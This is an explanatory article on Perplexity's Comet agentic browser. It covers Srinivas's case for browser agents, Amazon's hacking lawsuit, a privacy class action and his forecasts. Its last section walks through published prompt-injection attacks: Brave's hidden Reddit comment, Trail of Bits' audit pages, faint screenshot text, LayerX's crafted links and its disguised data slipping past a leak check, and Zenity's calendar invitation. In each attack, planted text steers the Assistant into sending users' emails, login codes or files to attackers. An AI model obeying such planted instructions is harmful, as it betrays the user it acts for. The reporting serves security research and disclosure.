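# Aravind Srinivas on the Comet browser and agentic AI browsing

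## What Comet is and why Srinivas puts agents in the browser

Comet is an agentic web browser, which means it has a built-in AI agent that can open pages, click, type and complete tasks for the user, as well as answer questions. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released it in July 2025. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, has argued since before the release that the browser is the best place to build such agents, and that it will come to work like an operating system.

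Srinivas interned at Google's AI labs before he became a competitor, according to Kahn's profile *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI* (2025), which put Perplexity's value at $18 billion. Several AI startups were then building browsers because they believed Google's Chrome had become vulnerable, and *AI startups believe Google’s Chrome is vulnerable* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described Perplexity as the leader among them. The first version of Comet ran on Mac and Windows, and Perplexity offered it by invitation and to subscribers paying $200 a month. The company made it free to everyone on 2 October 2025, a date given in a court complaint against Perplexity that Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) summarises.

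Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source code that Google maintains and that Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Brave also use. In *Perplexity’s CEO on why the browser is AI’s killer app*, a July 2025 interview with Heath for The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, Srinivas gave two reasons for this choice. He thought Chromium was already secure and fast enough that nobody needed to redo that work. The other reason was habit, since Comet looks like Chrome and new users can import their Chrome data and extensions with one click. Srinivas said this import onboards the AI as well as the user, because an agent that starts with the user's existing logins can do something useful straight away.

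A Chrome user would notice one new feature in Comet, the sidecar, a panel beside the web page that opens the browser's agent, the Comet Assistant. Srinivas said the most common use of Comet was also the dullest, with people opening the sidecar and asking for something related to the page they were on. A user with a long interview open on YouTube might ask what the guest said about one topic, then have the Assistant send the passage to colleagues on Slack.

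### One request, from prompt to click

One of Srinivas's examples is ordering a magnesium supplement that the user has often bought on Amazon. The user types the request into the sidecar. Comet, running on the user's computer, fetches the Amazon page and displays it as Chrome would, and Amazon recognises the customer, who has already signed in. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser view to Perplexity's servers, where AI models determine the next step and return navigation instructions. The Assistant carries these out in the user's browser, and any new request to Amazon comes from the user's machine.

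The description of screenshots and instructions comes from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which needed to know their path to decide a lawsuit. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes it, including the judges' remark that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The Assistant may use more than screenshots, since Srinivas also spoke of extracting a page's DOM, the structured tree of text, links and buttons from which a browser draws the page.

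So the login and the clicking stay on the user's machine, but the reasoning happens on Perplexity's machines, and a picture of whatever the logged-in page shows has to be sent there. Srinivas acknowledged this to Heath, saying that the strongest models run on servers. He said people wrongly believe that AI is private only if everything stays on the device, and that this expectation was one of the main reasons Apple was struggling to ship AI features.

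### The argument for the browser

Srinivas summarized his case in April 2025 in a Verge newsletter, *Perplexity’s CEO on fighting Google and the coming AI browser war*. He said Perplexity was making a browser because it "might be the best way to build agents", and he called a browser "essentially a containerized operating system". An operating system runs programs and controls what each of them can reach, and a container is a closed-off environment that holds a program together with what it needs to run. A browser resembles both because each website is in effect an app, and the browser keeps one site's data apart from another's. The user is also already signed in to many of these sites. Srinivas's agent would use them through hidden tabs, read their pages on the user's machine, reason about what it found and act.

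By July he had developed the remark into an argument. People want an agent that can take a job from instruction to completion, he argued, and to do that it needs context from the user's mail, calendars, shops and other services. It also has to be logged in to the user's accounts already, or it will stop at every step to ask for a password, and it must be able to act in those accounts. Since models still make mistakes, a person has to be able to step in and finish the job.

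A browser supplies all of this in one place. The pages provide the context. The browser also holds logged-in sessions, in which websites already recognise the user, so whoever controls the browser can act in the user's accounts. The agent acts through the same buttons and forms the user would use. The user can take over without switching programs, because the agent works in a browser window, which people have known for decades.

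Srinivas granted that no agent is foolproof, and his reassurance depended on the user being able to watch the agent, stop it and take over. That works for an agent in a visible tab. It works less well for the hidden tabs of the April version, or for the way he expected people to use Comet, launching several jobs that run for minutes in the background while they scroll through social media. Someone who is looking at something else supervises only at the end, or when the agent asks. Srinivas did say that users can make the agent ask for permission, but he also said that an agent needs to do a lot of its work without asking.

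In April, Srinivas used "operating system" to describe what a browser already is, but by the July *Decoder* interview he meant the browser he wanted to build. Those background jobs would run in it all the time, and some would start without a prompt, such as an agent that keeps following up with job candidates. He admitted that this would not be easy with the technology of the day. He expected that once tasks lasting several minutes ran reliably, people would want to do everything in the browser and feel that the rest of the computer hardly mattered.

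Srinivas also had a commercial reason to build a browser. He thought the race to make the everyday chatbot was over, and he did not consider Perplexity a contestant. A browser retains users better than a chatbot does, and Comet sends their searches to Perplexity by default. He said that moving even 1% of Chrome's users to Comet would be a massive win. Forward Future's *Perplexity CEO on Building Comet Browser* quotes him as putting the opportunity at 15 billion queries a day, most of them typed into a browser's search box.

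None of this makes the technical argument wrong, but it may help explain how the claim grew. In April Srinivas said the browser "might be" the best way to build agents, and by the end of the July interview he was calling it "the only way". The four requirements show that a browser is a convenient place to meet them all, but not that nothing else could, and Srinivas had said as much earlier in the same interview.

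### MCP and Operator

The main alternative at the time was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models exchange data and commands directly with other software. An agent connected to a calendar through MCP can fetch Tuesday's meetings without opening the calendar's website. Heath told Srinivas that Anthropic, OpenAI and others saw MCP as the way to build agents at scale.

Srinivas's first reason for putting agents in the browser was that he wanted to ship now. He said the industry had talked about agents for two years and nobody had shipped one that worked, though he thought MCP would matter over the next five years. His second reason was security. MCP requires authentication tokens, which prove a user has signed in, to move between the user's machine and other people's servers, and he considered that far riskier than keeping logins in the browser. He also expected agents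 that rely on MCP to be only as good as the servers that other companies maintain for it. He disagreed with Heath's description of MCP as an orchestration layer. He said it is a communication protocol and does not solve the hard part, which is knowing what to look for, what to do with it and what to try when a step fails.

Srinivas made the same security objection to Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. He complained that it tried to create server-side versions of all the user's apps, which meant logging in to them on OpenAI's machines.

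Srinivas is right that a login that never leaves the laptop cannot leak from someone else's server, but this protects only against credential theft. An agent in a logged-in session can do damage without anyone stealing a password, for instance by obeying instructions hidden in a web page, an attack called indirect prompt injection. MCP can be safer in that a token can limit an agent to one job, such as reading a calendar, while a logged-in session normally lets it do everything the user can. His point about reasoning applies to both approaches, since an agent using a browser must also work out what to look for. Srinivas was betting that reasoning models had become good at working with pages designed for people.

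Srinivas was open to methods other than browser agents. Perplexity would use MCP connectors for services such as Notion, Linear and GitHub wherever they worked better than an agent that opens tabs and clicks, judging by speed, reliability and cost. The company has since moved further from a purely browser-based design with Perplexity Computer, a February 2026 agent product that runs long tasks on remote machines.

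### Amazon's objection

Srinivas told Heath that the agent reaches websites in the "literal same way" as the user does. Amazon disagreed, and it has been in court with Perplexity over the issue since November 2025.

Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity declined to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was at work, which would have allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 and accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported.

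The suit rests on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district court found that Amazon would probably succeed, and issued a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. The law firm Cooley concluded in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) that once a website has prohibited agents, continued access may break the law even if the user has agreed to it. By 2 April the court had put the injunction on hold while Perplexity appealed, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

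On 4 August 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. They had to decide who "accesses" Amazon when the Assistant is used. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their finding that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges then used the path of the requests to decide between the user and Perplexity. The user's browser contacts Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, and the judges held that those server activities alone do not amount to entering Amazon's computers. They based this on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*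 (Rijo, 2026) notes that the brief's technical account fitted what both companies had told the court. The California claim failed for the same reason.

The judges also reasoned that if Perplexity's help counted as illegal access, customers who asked for it might be criminally liable too, and they doubted that Congress had intended that. They found Amazon's evidence of harm thin, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

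This is a win for Srinivas's premise, though a narrower one than it sounds. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari filling in an address at checkout, and Amazon had replied that Perplexity also likened it to an efficient human shopper. According to Rijo, the judges did not choose between these comparisons. They said the Assistant appears to do more than passively collect data, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The ruling does not address other legal claims, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where this leaves users. If they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might be able to sue them.

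The ruling adds an argument for a local browser over a remote one that Srinivas had not made in 2025. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, advises AI companies that designs in which the user's device contacts the website are less likely to raise problems under the CFAA, and that an agent that contacts the website's servers itself may be treated differently. On that reading, an agent that browses from a company's own machines, as Operator did, looks more legally exposed.

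In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. On 21 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of having told the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. This is an allegation by the losing side, but it could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on the facts the judges had, especially which machine connects to Amazon.

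### What leaves the computer without a prompt

Heath also asked whether Perplexity could see the data that a new user imports from Chrome. Srinivas said no. He said that the agent accesses that data only when a prompt requires it, that Perplexity does not store a user's entire Amazon history on its servers, and that users can have their prompts deleted.

Two Californians sued Perplexity on 27 November 2026 over a related promise. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported for Engadget that their proposed class action, *Libiran v. Perplexity AI*, concerns whether Comet's Browsing History Access Setting works. Perplexity's description of the setting, quoted in the complaint, is that it controls whether Comet can look at the user's browsing history and act on websites. The plaintiffs say that they turned it off and never opened the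 Assistant while browsing, but that Comet still sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited.

Bot Mutiny describes the mechanism the plaintiffs allege. Comet comes with extensions that install themselves. One watches the active tab from the moment the browser opens and passes each new address to a second, which sends it to Perplexity with device and visitor identifiers. The plaintiffs say this stops in a tab once a conversation with the Assistant begins there. They suggest that Perplexity seems to use the address to prepare suggested prompts, such as an offer to summarise the article, but object that this purpose doesn't exist while the panel is closed. A full address can reveal a lot, and the passage of Engadget's report reproduced in Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026) mentions search queries, passwords and account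 numbers.

Srinivas's answer to Heath could still be literally true if the plaintiffs are right, because he was talking about what the agent reads to carry out a task, and their claim is about page addresses that other parts of the browser send. Their claim conflicts more directly with a sentence they say Perplexity displays under the switch: "Comet sends data to Perplexity only when necessary to complete your request." A user who read that would expect Comet to send nothing unless they had made a request.

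The technical account comes entirely from the plaintiffs, whose filing includes no independent test results and does not identify the versions of Comet it describes. Their account should be easy to check for any one version by turning the setting off, leaving the Assistant closed and recording what the browser sends. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on 29 November, Perplexity had not filed an answer and the court had not decided whether the suit could go ahead as a class action.

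## Recruiting, scheduling and the work Srinivas expects agents to do

Srinivas's best-known example of agent work is a recruiting job. When Heath asked him in July 2025 where Comet was struggling, he said it was not yet good at long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps and take an agent minutes or hours. As an example, he said he wanted a complete list of engineers who had studied at Stanford and had worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, including people who had since left. The agent would put them in a Google spreadsheet with links to their LinkedIn profiles and look up their email addresses in ZoomInfo, a database of business contacts. It would then draft each of them a personal message proposing a coffee chat.

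After this outreach, the agent would watch for replies, update each candidate's status in the spreadsheet and write back to those who answered. It would check Srinivas's calendar, resolve conflicts, schedule the chats and send him a brief before each meeting.

Srinivas said Comet could already do parts of the outreach, but the user had to combine them. He did not list the parts, but elsewhere in the interview he said that the Assistant searched LinkedIn better than LinkedIn's own paid product and that the Gmail and calendar connections already worked well. So he seems to have thought that the individual steps mostly worked but the agent could not yet chain them.

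Srinivas predicted that "six months to a year from now, it can do the entire thing". He said this directly after describing the outreach, before he had mentioned replies or calendars, and later introduced the follow-up as an ambition with no date. His forecast, which covers January to July 2026, therefore applies only to the outreach.

Srinivas was betting on reasoning models. He thought one that was only slightly better, perhaps GPT-5 or "Claude 4.5", might let a browser agent do a recruiter's week of "sourcing and reach outs" from a single prompt. He thought Perplexity would also have to test the agent, manage its prompts and train smaller supporting models, which he described as the company's expertise.

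### What the press made of it

The claim reached many readers through Gizmodo's *AI Will Replace Recruiters and Assistants in Six Months*, a headline that attributed the prediction to Srinivas. He had said six months to a year, and he was talking about a week's worth of sourcing and outreach. He did not mention interviewing candidates, advising managers or negotiating offers, which are also part of a recruiter's job.

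Gizmodo added the executive assistants. Srinivas does not mention them in the published interview or in an automatic transcript of the episode's audio, Heath's *Perplexity CEO on why the browser is AI's killer app* (2025). Gizmodo inferred them from the scheduling steps, and so applied a six-month deadline to scheduling, which had no deadline in Srinivas's example.

Gizmodo's idea of replacement has a basis in Srinivas's own remarks. When he explained why people would pay for the recruiting prompt, he said the alternatives were to spend the time yourself, hire a sourcing consultant or hire "a full-time sourcer whose only job is that". A sourcer finds candidates for recruiters to approach. If the prompt worked as he described, it would compete directly with that job.

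### Why long tasks fail

Heath had tried Comet briefly and called it "a little brittle or unpredictable". At his request, it opened the booking page for a particular flight and filled in some of the details. But when he asked for everyone who followed him on X and worked at Meta, it gave him one name, and he knew there were many more. He also asked for his last interview with Perplexity's chief executive, and Comet replied that it could not find the interview while displaying a link to it.

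The Meta request is a small version of the first step in the recruiting job, since both require finding every person who meets two conditions. Such tasks are awkward to delegate because the user cannot see who is missing. Heath caught the error only because he already knew part of the answer, and a recruiter looking for strangers usually doesn't.

Srinivas said that most of the uses Perplexity advertised should work, though not every time. He thought Comet would become completely reliable "in a matter of months", and he preferred to release it early to people who enjoyed using it while it improved. Everyone else could use the sidecar for simpler requests until the agent was stable.

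An agent that handles single steps well can still fail at long jobs. If a job has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. Suppose a recruiter wants to contact 30 people, and for each one the agent must find the profile, copy the link, find the email address and write the draft. That makes 120 steps. The figures in the table illustrate the formula and are not measurements of Comet.

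| Chance that each step succeeds | All 10 steps succeed | All 120 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Real agents can do better or worse than this model predicts. An agent can notice a mistake and try again. If it fixed half of its errors, a step that succeeds 95% of the time would succeed 97.5% of the time, and a ten-step task would succeed about 78% of the time. But errors are often not independent, because an agent that picks the wrong John Smith on LinkedIn will then find the wrong email address and write the wrong message. Recruiting also tolerates more errors than the table implies, since a list with 28 correct contacts out of 30 is still useful.

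The arithmetic partly supports Srinivas's bet. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice in a single request, but it would make a 120-step job usually succeed instead of usually fail. This is presumably what he meant when he said a slightly better model could make these things "suddenly possible".

### Perplexity Computer

Perplexity's main attempt at such jobs is Perplexity Computer, a separate product from Comet that launched on 25 February 2026. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, wrote that it runs in the cloud and can work on a task for hours or even months. It splits a task into parts and sends each to whichever AI model does that part best. "The orchestration is the product," Srinivas told her. "The model is a tool." At launch, Computer used 19 models. Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated the work and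 wrote code, Google's Gemini did deep research and ChatGPT 5.2 handled broad searches.

An agent running in the cloud suits the follow-up part of Srinivas's recruiting example, because candidates may take days to answer and an agent on a laptop cannot check for replies while the laptop is off.

Srinivas also argued that running agents in the cloud was safer. He compared Computer with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people typically run on their own machines with broad access to files, passwords and settings. He likened that approach to malware because such an agent can easily damage data or expose secrets. Computer works remotely in a locked-down environment, and he said using it was more like giving work to a colleague on Slack than watching an AI take over your screen.

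Seven months earlier, Srinivas had objected to MCP and Operator because they move a user's access onto other people's machines. Computer relies on this kind of remote access. Perplexity's *What is Computer?* lists authenticated connections to Gmail, Outlook, Slack and other services. Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, reports that subscribers have also been able to connect other tools through MCP since March 2026.

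Both arguments can be right because they concern different dangers. Keeping a login on the laptop protects it from a breach of someone else's server, while running the agent elsewhere protects the user's files from its mistakes. Neither stops an agent with permission to send email from sending the wrong message. Srinivas stressed a different danger each time, and in both cases it was the one that Perplexity's new product avoided.

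By 13 March, about two weeks after the malware comparison, Perplexity had also moved beyond the cloud by announcing Personal Computer, an always-on agent for a dedicated Mac mini that combines Computer with the user's local files and apps. That sounds a lot like the OpenClaw setups Goldman had described. Perplexity promised a record of everything the agent did, a kill switch and a request for approval before each sensitive action. Its claim to be safer than OpenClaw now depended more on those controls than on where the agent ran.

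In September the company added Portable Computer, which runs the models and the agent entirely on a Windows or Linux PC with a powerful Nvidia graphics card. A fully local mode for Macs followed in the autumn. Perplexity recommends 36 GB of memory for the Mac version, more than many ordinary laptops have. Users who run everything on their own device give up the large server models that Srinivas considered essential in 2025.

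### Whether the forecast came true

A fair test of the forecast would be to give Comet or Computer the Stanford and Anthropic prompt, compare the result with a hand-checked list, and count the missing people, wrong addresses and unusable drafts. Perplexity does not report such a test in its release notes, so the forecast has to be judged on indirect evidence.

Perplexity did add most of the necessary features. By October 2025 it was offering its highest-paying subscribers an email assistant that it said could schedule meetings, and it had announced a "background assistant" that would run several tasks at once, according to BusinessGhana's *Perplexity’s Comet AI browser now free*. In November 2025 it upgraded Comet to work across several tabs, for example by copying data from a web page into a spreadsheet. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*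 cites Perplexity's own figure of about 23% better performance on longer tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without a starting point, because a rise from 40% to 49% and a rise from 80% to 98% would both be improvements of about 23%.

Perplexity claims on its help page for Computer that one prompt can take a task from research and analysis to a finished document, an email and a scheduled follow-up. Those steps cover most of the recruiting example. The deadline passed in mid-July 2026, and according to Releasebot's entry for 27 July, Computer was becoming available inside the Comet Assistant. In October Perplexity added Automations, which can respond to events. One suggested use is drafting the next step when an important customer has not replied for four days.

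In early November, Perplexity launched Teammates, as Moon (2026) reported in *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks*. A user gives a teammate an ongoing job, such as checking email and calendar every morning and preparing notes for the day's meetings. This is close to the proactive brief Srinivas had described.

These are all the company's descriptions of its own products. Karo (2026) gives a user's view in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, a review written after nine months of almost daily use. Karo gave Computer 9 out of 10 for turning research into a finished document and 7 out of 10 for automation and recurring work, commenting that "runs need checking". This is one person's experience, and the scorecard has no category for recruiting, but the scores are consistent with agents having become capable before they became dependable.

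Better evidence is available on the models behind these products. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21%.

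That is a large gain in 13 months, and it supports Srinivas's bet that models would improve quickly. It doesn't show whether his forecast was right, because the index measures freelance projects and the 41.3% came four months after his deadline. Even then, the best agent fell short of a professional on more than half of the projects. Recruiting outreach may be easier than the average freelance project, but the index doesn't measure that.

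His prediction about reliability, that Comet would work every time within months, was less accurate. In August 2026 Perplexity reported that it had raised the "execution reliability" of the search system inside Computer from 81.9% to 92.6%. The release notes did not define the term, but if it means the share of runs that succeed, as it appears to, about 7% of runs still failed more than a year after he spoke.

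On balance, Srinivas was right about the direction and may have been right about the timing. By July 2026 Perplexity was selling a product designed to do this kind of work from one prompt. It remains unproven whether that product could produce the complete and accurate list he asked for.

The six months in Gizmodo's version ended in January 2026. Checking it would require employment figures for recruiters and executive assistants, which the article did not provide. Even a fall in recruiting jobs could be the result of an ordinary slowdown in hiring rather than automation. A successful demonstration of the prompt would not be conclusive either, because an employer might use the saved week to contact more candidates.

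### What a task costs

Srinivas expected people to pay for such jobs one at a time. Someone without the $200 monthly subscription might pay $20 in advance for the list of Stanford graduates who had worked at Anthropic, rather than spend three hours on the task, though elsewhere in the interview he valued the whole outreach job at a week of a recruiter's work. His other example was an advertiser who wants an agent to study rival brands' advertisements and the prices of a hundred search keywords. He argued that paying $2,000 for the prompt would make sense if the answer helped earn a few million dollars.

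Computer does charge by usage. Perplexity sells credits at 100 for $1, so his $20 would buy 2,000. Its help page on credits gives a typical range of 350 to 950 credits ($3.50 to $9.50) for a multi-step report and 2,400 to 9,800 ($24 to $98) for large projects, which include data collection. The page doesn't list a price for recruiting tasks, but $20 was a good guess at the scale.

The $2,000 prompt is far above those ranges. It would use 200,000 credits, or 20 months of the top consumer plan's allowance. Srinivas was imagining a price based on what the answer was worth to the customer, while Perplexity's credits pay for the computing power a task uses.

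He had also set the condition that the agent finishes the job and the customer is satisfied with its success rate. Perplexity restores the credits if a task fails because of an error on its side, but does not automatically refund them if the task finishes with a poor result. A recruiter whose list missed half the candidates would normally pay the full price, and might not know anything was wrong.

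Usage pricing then seems to have reached Comet itself. On 20 August 2026, a Reddit user complained that using the agentic browser now required Computer and "very expensive credits". The AI Downside's *‘Comet Has Been Gutted’* (2026) included this among similar complaints and warned that Reddit posters are not a representative sample of customers. On 15 September, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that Perplexity had started requiring Computer credits for Comet's core browser control and that paying Pro subscribers were angry.

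On its help page about credits, Perplexity says that only Computer uses them and does not mention Comet, which neither confirms nor rules this out. In July, the company announced Computer in the Comet Assistant as an addition and did not mention removing anything. The reports would be consistent with both statements if Comet now passes browser control to Computer, because each such task would then use credits.

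The change would hurt Pro subscribers most, because their plan included no monthly credits after a one-time bonus expired. Perplexity may have softened the change since then. According to Karo, paid Pro plans began to include a weekly amount of Computer usage on 9 November.

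## How hidden instructions can take over a browser agent

Srinivas wants the agent in the browser because the user is already logged in there. But the agent also has to read the pages it visits, and strangers write much of what they contain, including comments, emails and calendar invitations. The agent may follow a stranger's instructions as if they came from the user, which is called indirect prompt injection.

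### Why the attack works

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a Comet user asks for a summary of a page, the request and the page reach the model in the same sequence. Developers can label the two parts and train the model to give the user's part priority, but this produces only a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's design prevents it from following an instruction in the page. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, observed that after nearly three years of attempts nobody had demonstrated a convincing way to make a model distinguish the two parts. If a chatbot that only produces text follows such an instruction, it may give a bad answer, but an agent can also take actions such as opening the user's mail.

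Browsers have an older defence against hostile pages, the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in a web address, so Reddit and Gmail have different origins. A script on a Reddit page therefore cannot read a user's Gmail, even when the browser is logged in to both sites.

The policy restricts code supplied by websites, but the Comet Assistant is part of the browser. It can open Gmail and read the inbox as the user would. If it then types what it read into a form on Reddit, the data moves from one site to the other through the model's input and output. No Reddit script has accessed Gmail, so the browser has no violation to block.

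### Brave's Reddit attack

Engineers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found this weakness in Comet while building their own browsing agent. Chaikin and Sahib described their demonstration in *Agentic Browser Security* on 20 August 2025.

An attacker posts a Reddit comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. A user opens the thread in Comet and clicks the button that summarises the page. Comet's Assistant reads the covered text along with the rest of the page and follows the instructions. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and finds their email address. It then starts a new login with that address, which makes Perplexity email the user a one-time code. It opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the code. Finally, it posts the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, and the attacker can use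 them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

The user did nothing after asking for the summary. The one-time code gave no protection because it only proves that whoever is logging in can read the account holder's email, which the Assistant could do.

Chaikin and Sahib warned that the same method could reach bank accounts and company systems. They demonstrated it on a Perplexity account but gave no figure for how often it worked. But an attacker doesn't need it to work every time, because one comment can reach thousands of readers.

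Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and released a first fix, but Brave found on 28 July that the fix was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish its findings, and on 13 August its last test before publication suggested that the problem was fixed. After publication Brave tested again, found that Perplexity had still not fully blocked this kind of attack, and reported it a second time.

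Perplexity's head of communications gave a different account. "This vulnerability is fixed," the company said in a statement quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, adding that it had worked directly with Brave on the fix. Both accounts could be true if Perplexity made the statement before Brave's last test, or was referring only to the exact attack in the first report.

Brave had a commercial interest in making Comet look unsafe, but Willison thought Brave's criticism applied to its own plans too, because he expected that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely.

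### What Perplexity knew at release

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet's Assistant in April 2025, about three months before it released the browser, and saw Comet leak a user's email in the tests. Trail of Bits published the results in February 2026 in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

The auditors first mapped how data could move between Perplexity's servers and the user's machine, which holds the cookies and browsing history. The Assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history connect the two. The auditors then built web pages to exploit those connections, using four techniques. Some pages contained instructions for summarising them, some posed as a security check such as a captcha, and others imitated messages from Comet's own system or from the user.

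Trail of Bits describes five working attacks that used these techniques, often in combination. Each one sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server, and the user only had to ask for a summary of the attacker's page. But in one case, a small change to the wording of a fake warning led the agent to recognise it as fake and ignore it.

The Trail of Bits audit is probably the best evidence that the weakness was real, because Perplexity paid for it and the company's security lead, Kyle Polley, endorsed it. Polley said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits does not report a retest of its own.

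Comet came out in July, and by the end of the month Brave had an attack that also began with a request for a summary and read the user's Gmail. Perplexity had most likely blocked the auditors' specific attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Brave found that Comet still passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's instructions.

So Perplexity knew at release that a web page could turn the Assistant against its user. It may have believed it had dealt with the problem, and the audit doesn't show that it knew of the specific flaw Brave would find, but it had good reason to expect more flaws like it. Its marketing was more confident, assuring businesses that the security they needed was "already built into the core of Comet", as quoted in Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*.

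The audit also bears on Srinivas's argument that MCP is riskier than keeping logins in the browser. When he told Heath this in July, his company already had five demonstrations of an attack that could take a user's email without a token or password, even though the login stayed in the browser.

### Screenshots and links

Brave's next report, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, was published on 21 October 2025 and describes an attack using images. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In the test, an image on the page contained text too faint for a person to notice. Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question. According to Willison, who reproduced the demonstration in his notes, the text contained instructions for the Assistant to look up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and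 take it to another website.

The user had to take the screenshot and ask about it, which is more than Brave's first attack required. But the test showed that inspecting a page's ordinary text would not be enough. Brave had reported the problem on 1 October and did not mention a fix when it published, and Willison said he could not tell whether there had been one.

The same report described a weakness in Fellou, another agentic browser, where asking the agent to visit a malicious page was enough for an attack to work. Brave concluded that the whole category had the problem. Perplexity's security team largely agreed, calling prompt injection unsolved in a 22 October blog post quoted by PPC Land. OpenAI said in December that such flaws were "unlikely to ever" be fully solved in agentic browsers, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*.

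LayerX, a company that sells browser security products, found an attack that needed only a link, not a malicious page. Comet can start a conversation from a question contained in a web address, so an attacker can put their own question in a link. When the user clicked such a link, the Assistant treated the attacker's words as a request and searched its memory and the services the user had connected. In one test it copied the user's emails to LayerX's server, and in another it took their calendar invitations. Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from leaving, but LayerX got past it by disguising the data.

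In this attack, the malicious text arrives in the place reserved for the user's request. Even a browser that perfectly separated the user's words from the page's would still have followed it, because it would have treated the attacker's text as the user's.

LayerX reported the attack on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Perplexity's position had changed by the time the story reached the press. A spokesperson told Perrigo (2025), in *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*, that the report had been badly worded and that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification. The spokesperson said that Perplexity had later found the problem independently and patched it, and that nobody had exploited it. According to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI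 Browser from Perplexity*, however, Perplexity considered the weakness beyond its control to fix.

These accounts are hard to reconcile completely. Perplexity might well have rejected LayerX's report because it was unclear and understood it only later, but the weakness was within its control, since it could patch it. Whoever was at fault, Perplexity first dismissed a problem that it later thought worth fixing. It made a similar complaint about another security firm, SquareX, saying it could not open the firm's bug report, according to SecurityWeek.

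In June 2026, LayerX demonstrated another attack, which presents a harmful request as part of a game. Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that all six AI browsing tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem. Comet was one of the six, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

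### From a calendar invitation to the user's files

The attacks described so far took data from online accounts. On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026), a company that sells security software for AI agents, disclosed two that went further.

Zenity's researchers set up one Google account as the attacker and another as the victim. The attacker sent the victim an invitation to a job interview, with instructions for the agent far down in the description, where few people would scroll. When the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting, the Assistant went to the attacker's website and from there to the files on the victim's computer. It found a file of dummy passwords, read it and sent the contents to the attacker. Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user has to ask Comet to deal with the invitation.

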